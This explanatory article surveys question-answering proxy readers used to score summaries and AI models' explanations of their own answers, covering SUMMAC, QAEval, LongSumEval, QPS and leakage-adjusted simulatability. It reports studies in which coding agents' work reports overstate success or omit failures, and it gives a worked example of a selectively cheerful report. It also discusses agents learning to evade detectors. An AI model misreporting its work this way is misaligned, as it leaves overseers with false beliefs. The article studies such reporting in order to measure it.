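# Question-answering proxy readers for scoring summaries and explanations

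## What is a proxy reader, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A question-answering proxy reader is a person or a language model that reads a short text in place of a long one and then answers test questions about the long one. The share of questions the reader answers correctly is the score for the short text. Researchers use these scores to evaluate summaries of documents and the explanations that AI models give of their own answers. In both cases, somebody will have to act on a short text that replaces much more material.

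The *source* is the full material, which may be a document, the log of an automated agent, or the behaviour of a model across many inputs. The *report* is the short text, such as a summary or explanation, that a reader gets instead of the source. The *reader's goal* is the decision or question the reader will use the report for. The *proxy reader* stands in for the real reader, and the *question sampler* is the procedure that determines which test questions come up and how often.

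### Why a report leaves things out

The work reports of AI coding agents can leave out most of what the agents did. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands for a developer, and it usually finishes with a message about its work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these messages with the logs in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 recorded sessions with real developers. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions behind it. They also used a language model as a proxy reader with a single fixed question. It saw only the report and had to list the types of action the report implied (reading, writing, running a command and so on). Its lists matched the logs with an average F1 of 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both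 missing and surplus items.

These figures count missing items but don't measure whether those items would have changed what the reader does next, so they don't show that the reports were bad. Readers don't need to hear about every file search, and a report that covered every action would be as long as the log. The reports were also almost equally sparse whether or not the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (the difference was about 1.6 percentage points), so a sparse report is not much of a warning sign.

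The loss is unavoidable because processing a text cannot add information about anything the text bears on. *COSMIC* (Darrin, Formont and colleagues, 2024) applies this standard result of information theory, called the data-processing inequality, to summaries. A summary therefore carries at most as much information about a given question as its source does, and may well carry less unless the summariser knows which question is coming.

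### An example: forty services on a new server

Suppose an agent has moved 40 of a company's services to a new server. Its log contains the answers to eight yes/no questions, but the report has room for four facts.

| Question | Answer from the log | Included in |
|---|---|---|
| Are at least 38 of the 40 services running? | Yes | Report A |
| Is the website up? | Yes | Report A |
| Did the move finish on time? | Yes | Report A |
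| Did it stay within budget? | Yes | Report A |
| Is billing working? | No | Report B |
| Did the agent take a backup? | No | Report B |
| Did the agent check the customer records after the move? | No | Report B |
| Is the old server still on? | No | Report B |

Report A consists of the four pieces of good news and Report B of the four pieces of bad news, all of them true. Eight yes/no questions have 256 possible combinations of answers, and each report narrows these to 16. The two are equally informative in this crude sense, but they would give a reader very different pictures of how the move went.

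### Why checking each sentence is not enough

The obvious way to check a report is to compare each statement with the source. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 reports sampled from SWE-chat and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They also built an automatic checker that extracts a report's claims and looks for support in the preceding log. Measured against their own annotations, it caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were flagged correctly.

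Such a check would catch the agent if Report A ended with "everything works". Overstatements of success like this are the largest group among the claims that Yang and colleagues classified, at 69%. But all four claims in Report A pass the check, and so would a report consisting only of "The website is up". The check starts from the sentences of the report and compares them with the log, so it misses any log entry that no sentence relates to.

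Yang and colleagues point out that rewarding only the absence of false claims favours omission. In one of their cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but for one of them, a button on a chart, it had added only some supporting code. A good correction keeps the claim for the other six places and flags the button. Deleting the whole claim also removes the error, but then the reader doesn't learn about the work the agent did.

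Omission does harm when the reader fills the gap wrongly. From here on, a *misleading report* is one that contains only true statements but leaves the reader with a less accurate belief about some question than before. Suppose billing failed in the move, and a manager had given it an even chance of surviving. Four pieces of good news may well push her close to certainty that it survived, which leaves her worse off than if she had read no report.

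Related concepts put more weight on what the speaker intends or does. *Beware of deception* (2023) defines a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally omits details which would significantly alter its meaning. Its example is the claim that electronic gadgets are mandatory for a census, which leaves out that the government will provide them. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) uses "paltering" for the active use of true statements to convey a misleading impression, and distinguishes it from the passive omission of relevant information. An agent's report can mislead in the same way without anyone intending it, so a definition based on the reader fits the present purpose better. *RCMN* (2026) takes this approach to public discourse, comparing the interpretation that a message encourages with the one that the evidence warrants. Defining the problem by the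 reader's beliefs also suggests a way to test for it, which is to ask the reader questions.

One could instead show a model both the report and the source and ask whether the report misleads. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) gives some reason for caution. On previews of news stories, general-purpose models that handle both text and images leaned towards "not misleading" and often missed harmful omissions. Models with explicit reasoning caught more of these omissions but raised many more false alarms. This is only weak evidence about reports like A and B, because news previews differ greatly from agents' logs.

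### The goal that the writer cannot see

The writer usually does not know what the reader wants to do. A writer who knew that the reader wanted to take payments today could put billing first. But several people may read the server report, including a finance officer who is closing the project's budget and an engineer who must decide whether to go back to the old machine. A second agent may also pick up the work a week later with no other record of what happened.

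This difficulty is much older than language models. Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, distinguished "tied" situations, where a summary's user, timing and purpose are known in advance, from "floating" ones, where they are not. Her example of a floating one is a service that mails summaries of book reviews to public librarians, who use them to decide what to buy. The writer does not know the individual librarians or what else will affect their purchases. She thought a general-purpose summary was an illusion, and that nobody can evaluate a summary properly without knowing what it is for.

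Asking readers what they want is of limited help. Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information Satisfaction* that readers rarely put everything relevant into a request. A biomedical researcher and a family doctor might type the same short query about a vaccine paper, though the researcher needs the methods and statistics and the doctor needs advice for patients. In the study, 20 volunteers judged summaries written in response to their own queries. Cachola and colleagues deliberately did not use agreement between judges as a check on quality, because two readers with different backgrounds should disagree about the same summary.

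Honesty rules have the same problem. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says Claude should avoid creating false impressions, including through "technically true statements" and "selective emphasis". It also gives Claude a weaker duty to volunteer information when Claude can reasonably conclude that the user would want it. To follow this rule, a model must first guess the user's goal.

When the goal is known, a good standard for a report is that the reader makes the same decision they would have made with the whole source. Sparck Jones proposes this standard for the librarians. Darrin and colleagues apply it to a political adviser, whose briefing succeeds if the politician makes the decisions that the original documents would have led to. The proxy-reader method approximates this standard when the goal is unknown. It replaces the one question the reader will bring with many sampled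 questions, in the hope that a report that does well on them will also serve the reader. Sparck Jones already knew of the method of testing whether questions about a source's key content can be answered from its summary. She accepted it as a rough preliminary tool but denied that it was an adequate basis for rigorous evaluation.

### The general template

Nearly all proxy-reader scores follow the same procedure:

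1. The question sampler draws a question that the source settles.
2. The proxy reader answers it from the report, without access to the source.
3. The evaluator compares this answer with the true one and gives credit.
4. After many draws, the evaluator averages the credit.

Write w(q) for the probability that the sampler draws question q, and c(R, q) for the credit that the proxy reader earns on q when it has report R. The expected score is then

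score(R) = Σ w(q) × c(R, q),

where the sum runs over all questions and the weights w(q) add up to 1.

In the server example, a correct answer earns a credit of 1, and a question on which the report is silent earns 0. If all eight questions have equal weight, both reports score 4 × 1/8 = 4/8. If each good fact instead has a weight of 0.2 and each bad fact a weight of 0.05, Report A scores 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 and Report B scores 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, though the reports and the log are unchanged. A reader deciding whether to take payments today needs to know that billing is down, which is only in Report B. For this reader, the new weights put the useless report far ahead of the useful one, although the same ranking would be right for the finance officer.

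In this example, Report A's score is the total weight on the four good facts. The comparison between the reports therefore depends entirely on the sampler, and choosing the questions means assuming something about readers' goals, even if nobody states the assumption.

Whoever builds such a score has to choose the proxy reader as well as the questions. The reader may be a person or a model, and readers differ in how much they know and how willing they are to infer. *LongSumEval* (2026), a method for summaries of long documents, instructs its model reader to use only what is explicitly in the summary and to return "UNANSWERABLE" otherwise. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) uses what it calls a softer criterion, under which a question counts as answered if the summary gives a reader enough information to answer it. An experienced engineer with Report A might wonder about the two services that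 "at least 38 of 40" leaves open. A reader following the *LongSumEval* instructions would only record that the report doesn't mention billing, and would not form the false belief that a hurried manager might.

The remaining choice is how to score the answers, which matters most for facts the report omits. A cautious reader of Report A answers "cannot tell" on the four missing facts and scores 4/8. A reader who guesses from the cheerful tone that billing works, that a backup exists and so on gets all four wrong and also scores 4/8. If the rules force a yes or no and the reader tosses a coin for those four, the average score rises to 6/8. Counting correct answers therefore gives the same score to a reader who recognizes which answers they don't know and a reader misled by the report, and a higher score to one who guesses blindly.

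### Summaries, explanations and two uses of the score

For summaries, the questions are about the source's content, and the *coverage score* is the share that a reader can answer correctly from the summary. *LongSumEval* also draws questions from the summary's own claims and checks whether the answers agree with the source. The share of answers that agree is a *consistency score*. Like the sentence-by-sentence check above, a consistency check cannot detect omissions, so the coverage score is needed for that.

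For explanations, the source is the behaviour of a *target model*, and the questions are about what this model would do. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. Someone who read this explanation would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The pork belly question is a *counterfactual*, a changed version of the original input, and its correct answer is whatever the target model replies, even if that reply is factually wrong. Chen and colleagues regard the explanation as factually correct but misleading, because it gives people a wrong idea of how GPT-4 will respond. The explanation corresponds roughly to Report A in the earlier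 example, and the model's behaviour to the log.

Scores of either kind have two uses. In evaluation, they compare reports or the systems that write them, and a poor choice of questions yields a wrong ranking. In training, the score becomes a reward, and the writing model changes to increase it. With weights of 0.2 and 0.05 and room for only four facts, training would push the agent towards Report A whenever a move went partly wrong. Yang and colleagues see a related danger in using their own checker to give feedback on reports at scale, because agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

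## How do question-answering metrics score a summary?

The first proxy readers were people. In 1992, Morris, Kasper and Adams studied how automatically condensing text affects reading comprehension. The US government completed a much larger trial, called SUMMAC, in May 1998. In that trial, 51 professional information analysts each spent 16 to 20 hours on the output of sixteen summarisation systems, according to *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999).

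### People deciding from summaries

In two of SUMMAC's three tasks, analysts made one decision about each newspaper article, either whether it was relevant to a topic or which of several topics it belonged to. They read the full article, a summary whose length the system set, a summary no longer than 10% of the article, or the article's first 10%. Nobody told them whether a text was a summary. The organisers compared the analysts' decisions with earlier relevance judgements on the full articles. This comes close to Sparck Jones's standard that a summary should lead readers to the same decision as the whole source.

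In the first task the systems knew the topic before they wrote:

| What the analyst read | F-score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 0.67 | 58.9 |
| Summary of any length | 0.64 | 33.1 |
| Summary of at most 10% | 0.53 | 19.8 |
| First 10% of the article | 0.42 | 23.2 |

The F-score combines the share of accepted articles that were relevant with the share of relevant articles that the analyst accepted. The difference between 0.67 and 0.64 was not statistically significant, so the longer summaries nearly halved the reading time with little or no loss of accuracy. The short summaries did reduce accuracy, because analysts wrongly rejected more articles. They did so in 26% of decisions with the full article, 35% with the short summaries and 41% with the openings, while they wrongly accepted an article in 5% to 8% of decisions whatever they read. Presumably, analysts who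 found nothing on the topic in a summary assumed the article didn't cover it.

In the second task the systems did not know the topic and had to write a general-purpose summary, which the analyst sorted into one of five categories or none. The F-score was 0.50 both with full articles and with summaries of any length, and the summaries saved no time. No system differed significantly from any other, whereas in the first task the best system had scored significantly higher than the worst (0.72 versus 0.56). Without a topic, the systems more often included the article's first sentence.

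The differences between summarisers may have vanished in the second task because the reader's goal was unknown, but that task was also much harder, so the trial cannot establish this. Two analysts who read the same full articles made the same decision only 56% of the time, compared with 69% in the first task. When readers with the whole source disagree this often, a score based on their decisions has limited ability to distinguish one summary from another.

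### SUMMAC's question-answering task

The third task is the closest precursor of today's metrics. Three evaluators each took one topic and wrote questions about the information that any relevant article would have to provide. For a topic on computer break-ins, the questions included who the known or suspected hacker was, how the break-in happened and over what period. Each evaluator then marked the passages in 30 articles that answered the questions. Eight of the systems summarised the articles using the topic but without access to the questions.

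The evaluators compared each summary with the marked passages. Write n₁ for the number of correct answers in the summary, n₂ for the number of partly correct ones (those with too little context) and n₃ for the number of questions that the article answers. There were two scores:

strict = n₁ / n₃

lenient = (n₁ + 0.5 × n₂) / n₃

The final score was the average of the strict and lenient scores. For example, if an article answers five questions and the summary gives two of the answers in full and two in part, the strict score is 0.4, the lenient score is 0.6 and the average is 0.5.

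An answer in a misleading context scored zero, the same as an answer the summary had left out. The evaluator already knew the answer and looked for it in the summary, and didn't have to answer the question from the summary alone, so a summary could not give the evaluator a false belief.

The longest summaries, at 35% to 40% of the article's length, scored highest. Extra text can only add answers, so comparisons using such scores need a length limit. Mani and colleagues also found that a simple program that measured the overlap between a summary and the marked answers produced scores that correlated with the evaluators' scores at above 0.97. NIST's *TIPSTER Text Summarization Evaluation Conference (SUMMAC)* (2000), the official overview, lists this automatic scoring among the trial's main results. Overlap worked so well partly because most of the systems copied passages from the article, so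 a correct answer usually appeared in the article's own words. The program still needed people to write the questions and mark the answers.

### The automatic pipeline

Later metrics automated those two jobs as well. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) describes the procedure that most of them share. The questions come from one text, and a model has to answer them from another.

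1. **Choose answers.** A program picks phrases from the first text, usually names and noun phrases.
2. **Generate questions.** A model turns each phrase and its surroundings into a question that the phrase answers. From "Billing failed after the move" and the phrase "billing", it might produce "What failed after the move?"
3. **Filter.** A second model answers the question from the first text. If it doesn't arrive at the original phrase, the program drops the question.
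4. **Answer.** The second model, which is the proxy reader, answers the remaining questions from the second text.
5. **Match.** The program compares each new answer with the original phrase.
6. **Average.** The mean of these comparisons is the score.

Not every metric includes the filter. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth, 2020) introduced a metric called QAEval and tested most of the other steps one at a time. The choice of answers matters a good deal. Questions about noun phrases covered 91% of the pieces of content that human annotators marked in the same texts, compared with 57% for questions about names alone.

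The weak points were answering the questions and matching the answers to the expected ones. On a 2008 benchmark of news summaries, only 14% of the questions had an answer in the summary, so the reader model had to recognise that most were unanswerable. Its F1 score for this was 92 out of 100 on the Wikipedia questions it was trained for, but only 52 here. When the model answered a question that was answerable, a human judge accepted 84% of its answers, while a program that required identical wording accepted 31%. In one example, the expected answer was "The February assassination" and the model replied "The killing of Lebanon's former PM Rafiq Hariri". The two phrases refer to the same event but share almost no words, so the reply got little or no credit.

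### Coverage and consistency as formulas

The same pipeline yields two very different scores depending on which text supplies the questions. For coverage, they come from the source, and the proxy reader answers them from the report. Write Q_D for the set of questions from the source D. Then

coverage(R) = (1/|Q_D|) × Σ c(R, q),

where the sum runs over the questions in Q_D and c(R, q) is the credit the reader earns on question q with report R. This is the general template from the previous section with equal weights.

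For consistency, the questions come from the report, and the reader answers them from the source. Write Q_R for this set, a_R(q) for the answer according to the report and a_D(q) for the answer according to the source. Then

consistency(R) = (1/|Q_R|) × Σ sim(a_R(q), a_D(q)),

where sim measures how similar the two answers are, from 0 to 1. *LongSumEval* adds a threshold of 0.6, below which a pair of answers earns nothing. Three pairs with similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 would therefore score (0.9 + 0.7 + 0)/3, or about 0.53.

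The two scores also differ in what counts as success. In *LongSumEval*, a question earns full coverage credit as soon as the reader finds some answer in the report, whether or not the answer is right. The server example shows the effect. Suppose the agent adds the false claim "billing works" to Report A, and suppose each claim gives rise to one question:

| Report | Coverage, any answer counts | Coverage, only correct answers count | Consistency |
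|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 4/8 | 4/8 | 4/4 |
| Report A plus "billing works" | 5/8 | 4/8 | 4/5 |
| "The website is up" | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/1 |

Under the first rule, the false claim raises coverage. The consistency score reflects the error, but it cannot detect omissions, as its full marks in the last row show. Reports A and B both get 4/8 and 4/4, so neither score distinguishes them.

### From APES to QAFactEval

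The early metrics differed mainly in where they got their questions. APES, introduced by Eyal and colleagues in 2019, removes names from a human-written reference summary and has a model fill in the blanks using the summary being scored. SummaQA appeared the same year in work on training summarisers with reinforcement learning, so researchers considered using these scores as rewards almost as soon as the scores were automated.

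FEQA and QAGS, both from 2020, checked summaries against the source document to find unfaithful claims. QAEval later adopted FEQA's method for building the question-writing model. QAGS also produced a set of human consistency judgements on news summaries, which researchers still use to test newer metrics. QAEval returned to using reference summaries, but with questions about every noun phrase, around 110 per summary. QuestEval, from 2021, generated questions from both the summary and the source. For QAFactEval, from 2022, Fabbri and colleagues tested combinations of the available question-writing and answering models and kept the best pair.

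Metrics such as QAEval generate their questions from a reference summary, so the questions only cover what its author chose to include. The choice of questions therefore depends on the author's judgment of what matters in the source.

Researchers judge these metrics by their correlation with human ratings, which they can calculate in two ways. They can average each system's scores over many articles and compare the resulting ranking of systems with the human one. Or they can take the summaries of one article, rank those, and average the agreement over articles. Deutsch and colleagues did both for 16 systems and 100 news articles, using expert ratings of how much important content each summary contained. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order as the experts, and 0 means no relation:

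| Metric | Ranking systems | Ranking summaries of one article |
|---|---|---|
| QAEval | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| APES | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| ROUGE-1 (words shared with the reference) | 0.62 | 0.26 |

QAEval was far better than word overlap at ranking systems but hardly better at ranking single summaries. Deutsch and colleagues suspect this is because errors by the reader model and the matching program largely cancel out over the thousands of questions behind a system's score, but not over the hundred or so behind a single summary. The correlation for single summaries rose from 0.31 to 0.58 when a person did the answering and matching on a small sample from the 2008 benchmark. The sample was too small for statistical significance, and the same change brought no clear gain in a test on 10 of the 100 news articles. Still, the increase fits the view that the reader was more of a problem than the questions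 on harder material.

The distinction affects how far one can trust a score. Someone choosing which summarisation system to buy needs the first column of the table, while anyone judging a single report, or rewarding a model for each report it writes, needs the second.

### Why the scores did not locate errors

A consistency score is an average over individual phrases, so it should also show which phrase is wrong. Kamoi and colleagues tested this on two collections of news summaries in which people had marked the faulty words. They compared QuestEval and QAFactEval with a baseline that flags any noun, number, adjective or pronoun in the summary that doesn't occur in the source. The question-based metrics were sometimes better and sometimes worse than simpler methods at scoring whole summaries, but the baseline was better at finding the faulty phrase on every dataset.

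Their main reason is that questions inherit errors from the summary. In their example, a summary says that someone has been collecting matchbox labels for the past 15 years. The source supports "matchbox labels" but contains nothing about 15 years. To check "matchbox labels", the pipeline generates the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" A careful reader of the source returns no answer, so the metric marks the correct phrase as an error. Among faulty summaries in one of the datasets, 93% of QAFactEval's questions and 45% of QuestEval's contained an unsupported detail of this kind.

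Shorter questions repeat fewer of the summary's errors but can be ambiguous. If a summary mentions heavy rain in Cambridgeshire, "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in the summary but may have several in the source. A reader who replies "Norfolk and Lincolnshire" makes a true phrase look false. Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions of different lengths for 150 summaries. No single length located errors better than the automatic questions did. Picking the best length for each phrase did help, but this requires knowing in advance where the errors are.

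Inherited errors probably explain only some of the metrics' mistakes. In one dataset, QAFactEval classified only 29% of the correct phrases as correct even when the question contained no inherited errors. About a quarter of the faulty words were also outside names and noun phrases, the only parts of a summary that either metric checks.

None of this hurts the score of the whole summary much, because only a summary that already contains an error can pass one on to the questions. A low consistency score is thus a reasonable sign that a summary contains an error, but a poor guide to where the error is. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that designers should prefer methods that test directly whether the source supports a statement, as the claim checker for agents' reports described earlier does. Coverage scores avoid this problem because their questions come from the source, not the summary. They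 can have other faults, which a later section covers.

### What language models changed

*LongSumEval* uses one general-purpose language model, following written instructions, to write and answer the questions, whereas older metrics used separate models trained for the purpose. The model writes between 6 and 12 questions about a document and ranks them by importance. They include "how" and "why" questions, which a method built on names and noun phrases rarely produces. The framework needs no reference summary, and it returns the unanswered questions to the model that wrote the summary as instructions for a revision.

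The reader has clearly improved. Three human evaluators found every one of the model's answers relevant to its question, and 99% of those with any content agreed with the document. Its refusals were less reliable, since one in eight of its "no answer" replies was wrong. (The same evaluators considered only 60% of the question sets complete.)

*Preserving What Matters* uses the same questions for every summary of a source, so two summaries can't score differently because they were tested on different questions. A model extracts 20 to 100 questions from the source once, each with an expected answer and a label for main points or supporting details. Under the softer criterion mentioned earlier, the reader only judges whether the summary would enable an answer, instead of answering the question itself. This avoids the matching problem in QAEval, but like the rule in *LongSumEval*, it gives credit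 without checking an answer against the source.

Agreement with people is harder to summarise than the headline figures suggest. *LongSumEval* measures it with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the metric and the human ratings put every pair in the same order and 0 if there is no relation. With the larger of its two language models, it reports the following (for consistency, the table gives the variant that compares answers by their shared words):

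| Dataset | Consistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (short news) | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Scientific papers | 0.455 | 0.443 |
| Government reports | 0.121 | 0.515 |
| Patents | 0.800 | 0.738 |
| Reddit posts | 0.252 | 0.262 |
| QAGS, two news sets | 0.311 and 0.191 | – |

The highest correlations probably come from ranking a handful of systems. Every SummEval value in the main comparison is a multiple of 1/60, as expected when ranking the 16 systems in that dataset that have human ratings. The patent set covers only six systems, and its 0.800 isn't statistically significant, while the 0.252 on Reddit posts is highly significant because that set has far more items. All the QAGS summaries come from a single system, so the metric can only rank individual summaries, and the correlation is 0.3 or less. QAEval shows the same pattern. Language models read much better than their predecessors,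 but there is still only modest evidence that a question-based score can distinguish a good individual report from a bad one.

Claims that the new metric beats the old ones also need care. *LongSumEval* only ties with SummaQA for coverage on SummEval, at 0.500, and it reports a correlation of exactly zero for QAEval. Deutsch and colleagues measured 0.77 for QAEval with the same statistic when they ranked systems on what appears to be the same set of human ratings. QAEval depends on reference summaries, so the two tests may have run it under different conditions, but the gap is large enough to make zero an unconvincing baseline. The new metric's results also depend on the language model. With the smaller one, its correlation for coverage on Reddit posts drops from 0.262 to 0.094, below both SummaQA and QuestEval.

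### Do the scores still separate good systems?

Interest in question-based scores has revived partly because the main alternative no longer distinguishes between modern systems, which get nearly full marks. In that alternative, a language model reads the summary, usually with the source, and grades qualities such as completeness on a fixed scale.

*SurveyBench* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found an extreme case in academic surveys, which are long articles reviewing a research field. It compared surveys by four AI systems with surveys by human authors on 20 topics. A model graded the content of each whole survey without a human-written one for comparison. The AI systems' average grades were between 4.97 and 5.00 out of 5, while the human authors had the lowest average, 4.94.

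Quizzes gave the opposite result. Sun and colleagues had a model write detailed questions from passages in good existing surveys. Another model answered them using only passages retrieved from the survey under test, and received no credit if the cited evidence was insufficient. On a scale where the human survey counts as 10, the AI systems scored between 1.48 and 3.19. Their surveys seldom helped answer, for example, how tile and pixel handling in computer graphics relates to how a graphics processor organises its work.

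So the quizzes do separate the surveys, but part of the gap comes from how the quizzes are written and scored. The questions are based on what human authors chose to write about, so an equally good survey with a different emphasis would lose points. An answer that is in the survey also earns nothing if the retrieval step misses it. Length may also affect scores, as it did in SUMMAC. The system with the best quiz score wrote by far the longest surveys. OpenAI's Deep Research scored only 1.97 on the quizzes, though it had the best content grades when the judge could compare with a human survey. The AI systems did much better on general questions that fit any field, such as one about the main stages of its history, and Deep Research won 77.5% of the pairwise comparisons on history.

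*Preserving What Matters* reports the same crowding at the top for ordinary summaries. On 445 contracts, the grades for avoiding hallucination (invented content) differed by about 0.002 across eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its question-based score, the Question Preservation Score or QPS, ranged from 0.27 to 0.75. The definition is

QPS = (main questions answered / all main questions) × (1 − supporting questions answered / all supporting questions).

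The wide range is less impressive because GPT-4o accounts for most of it. The other seven models lie between 0.60 and 0.75. GPT-4o also had the judge's lowest grade for completeness (0.71), and GPT-4.1-mini again had the highest (0.89). The plain share of questions answered varied about as widely as the completeness grade, from 0.09 to 0.28. Hallucination is also the wrong comparison for a coverage score, since eight models can all avoid inventing things and still differ greatly in what they leave out.

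When five models had to compress several documents into 100 words, the range of the QPS narrowed to 0.615–0.693, while the hallucination grades fell from about 10 out of 10 to between 3.6 and 7.0. *Preserving What Matters* attributes the drop in grades to the judge mistaking omissions for inventions, based partly on a reading of 30 poorly graded summaries. Scoring coverage and consistency separately guards against this confusion. But the confusion may not account for the whole drop, because two of the five models also did noticeably worse on a separate check of their facts against the source.

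A wide range shows that a score distinguishes between systems, but readers may not care about the distinction. *Preserving What Matters* leaves a comparison with human preferences to future work. That comparison is especially important for the QPS because its second factor lowers the score for every supporting question the summary answers. If someone labels the four pieces of good news in the server example as main points and the four pieces of bad news as supporting details, Report A gets a perfect 1, and a report with all eight facts gets 0, the same as a blank page.

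The penalty also reverses rankings in practice. On summaries of 235 screenshots from bug reports, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the largest share of all questions (50%) but had the lowest QPS of the eight models, while GPT-4o-mini answered 36% and had the highest QPS. *Preserving What Matters* advises against relying on this kind of penalised score where readers need the supporting details, as in audits and regulatory filings, and suggests reporting main and supporting coverage separately.

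## How can an explanation be scored by letting a reader predict the model?

To score an explanation, the evaluator has to run the target model to find out whether a reader's answer is right, a step that scoring a summary does not require. Early work on written explanations skipped this step. Researchers usually counted the phrases that a model's explanations shared with human ones (a score called BLEU), or asked people how good the explanations sounded. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes how BLEU can mislead. Suppose the right answer is A but the model chooses B. An explanation that argues for A resembles the human one and gets a higher BLEU score than one that argues for B, although it doesn't explain why the model chose B.

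### Plausibility, faithfulness and simulatability

*Plausibility* is how convincing people find an explanation, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, 2020) warn against confusing the two. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who already understood the model would not need an explanation.

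*Simulatability* is how well a person can predict the model's outputs. Chen and colleagues distinguish it from faithfulness using the example of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The weights are a perfectly faithful account of the model, but nobody can predict its outputs by reading them.

A false explanation can also help a reader predict the model. Suppose a bank's model rejects loan applicants because of their postcode but explains that it looks at income. If poor applicants mostly live in the postcodes that the model rejects, a reader who believes the explanation will predict most decisions correctly. The reader will be wrong about a rich applicant from a rejected postcode, so a prediction test exposes the false explanation only if it includes such cases. Inferring from good predictions that an explanation is faithful assumes that two models make the same predictions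 only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg spell out this assumption without endorsing it. A reader who just wants to know what the model will do doesn't need it, as long as the test cases resemble the ones the reader will meet.

### From a proposal to a test with people

The idea of testing explanations by prediction became a standard reference point with Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They asked how to judge an explanation without a specific end goal, which is the problem of the unknown reader's goal again. They suggested three simple experiments with people:

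- **Forced choice:** pick the better of two explanations.
- **Forward simulation:** predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, whether or not that output is correct.
- **Counterfactual simulation:** given an input, an output and an explanation, say what would have to change for the model to produce a different output.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also described evaluations without people, which use a formal proxy for an explanation's quality. They considered these most appropriate after human experiments had validated the proxy. A language model that plays the reader needs the same kind of validation.

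Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of simulation test with 32 students who had some background in computer science or statistics. They changed the counterfactual task so that participants saw an edited input and predicted the model's output on it. This is easier to run at scale than asking people to invent edits. Later work mostly uses this version.

The target models were two small neural networks. One predicted whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and the other used a census record to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five methods produced the explanations. LIME, for example, lists a few features of the input with estimated weights, and the Prototype method shows the most similar case the model has learned.

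In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They went back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations, and predicted the outputs on the new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted outputs on edited inputs, first without and then with an explanation of the model's output on the original. Four features of the design address weaknesses of earlier studies:

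1. The explained examples were separate from the test inputs, so an explanation could not simply state the answer.
2. Participants first made predictions without explanations, which gave a baseline.
3. The model was right on half of the inputs and wrong on the other half, so participants could not succeed by giving the correct answer every time.
4. Participants had to make a prediction for every input. If they could skip inputs, a method whose explanations applied to only a few cases would look better than it was.

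Before seeing explanations, participants predicted 63% of outputs correctly on film reviews and 71% on census records. The table gives the change in percentage points once they had the explanations:

| Method | Film reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor (a rule that is enough for the output) | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision Boundary (edits that flip the output) | −1.9 | +5.3 |
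| Composite (all four combined) | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on census records was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same responses by type of test, the Prototype method also had a significant gain of 9.5 points on counterfactuals. That makes two significant gains in 20 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about one. But the margins of error were roughly 9 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. No group repeated the test without explanations, so some of the gains may come from seeing the same material twice.

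The participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the system's output. The Composite explanations were among the best rated in both domains, but they did not clearly improve participants' predictions. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. This range is consistent with a weak relationship, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people can tell which explanations help them.

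### When the explanation gives the answer away

Written explanations make the first control harder to apply, because they usually discuss one particular input and often repeat the model's answer, which Hase and colleagues call *leakage*. One of their questions asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with the options "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". The explanation is that someone who runs too hard is likely to be exhausted. A reader can pick the model's answer from this sentence without seeing the question.

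An explanation can also leak the model's answer without naming it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning, but they would help users decide when to trust it. In a prediction test, a reader who knows the correct answer to a yes/no question could also see highlighted commas and infer that the model gave the other answer.

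*Leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS) corrects for this with three predictions per item. The reader predicts the model's output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, the item goes into the leaking group, and otherwise into the non-leaking group. Write bᵢ = 1 if the reader is right about item i with both texts and aᵢ = 1 if the reader is right with the input alone, and 0 otherwise. Then

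LAS₁ = average of (bᵢ − aᵢ) over the leaking items,

LAS₀ = average of (bᵢ − aᵢ) over the non-leaking items,

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2.

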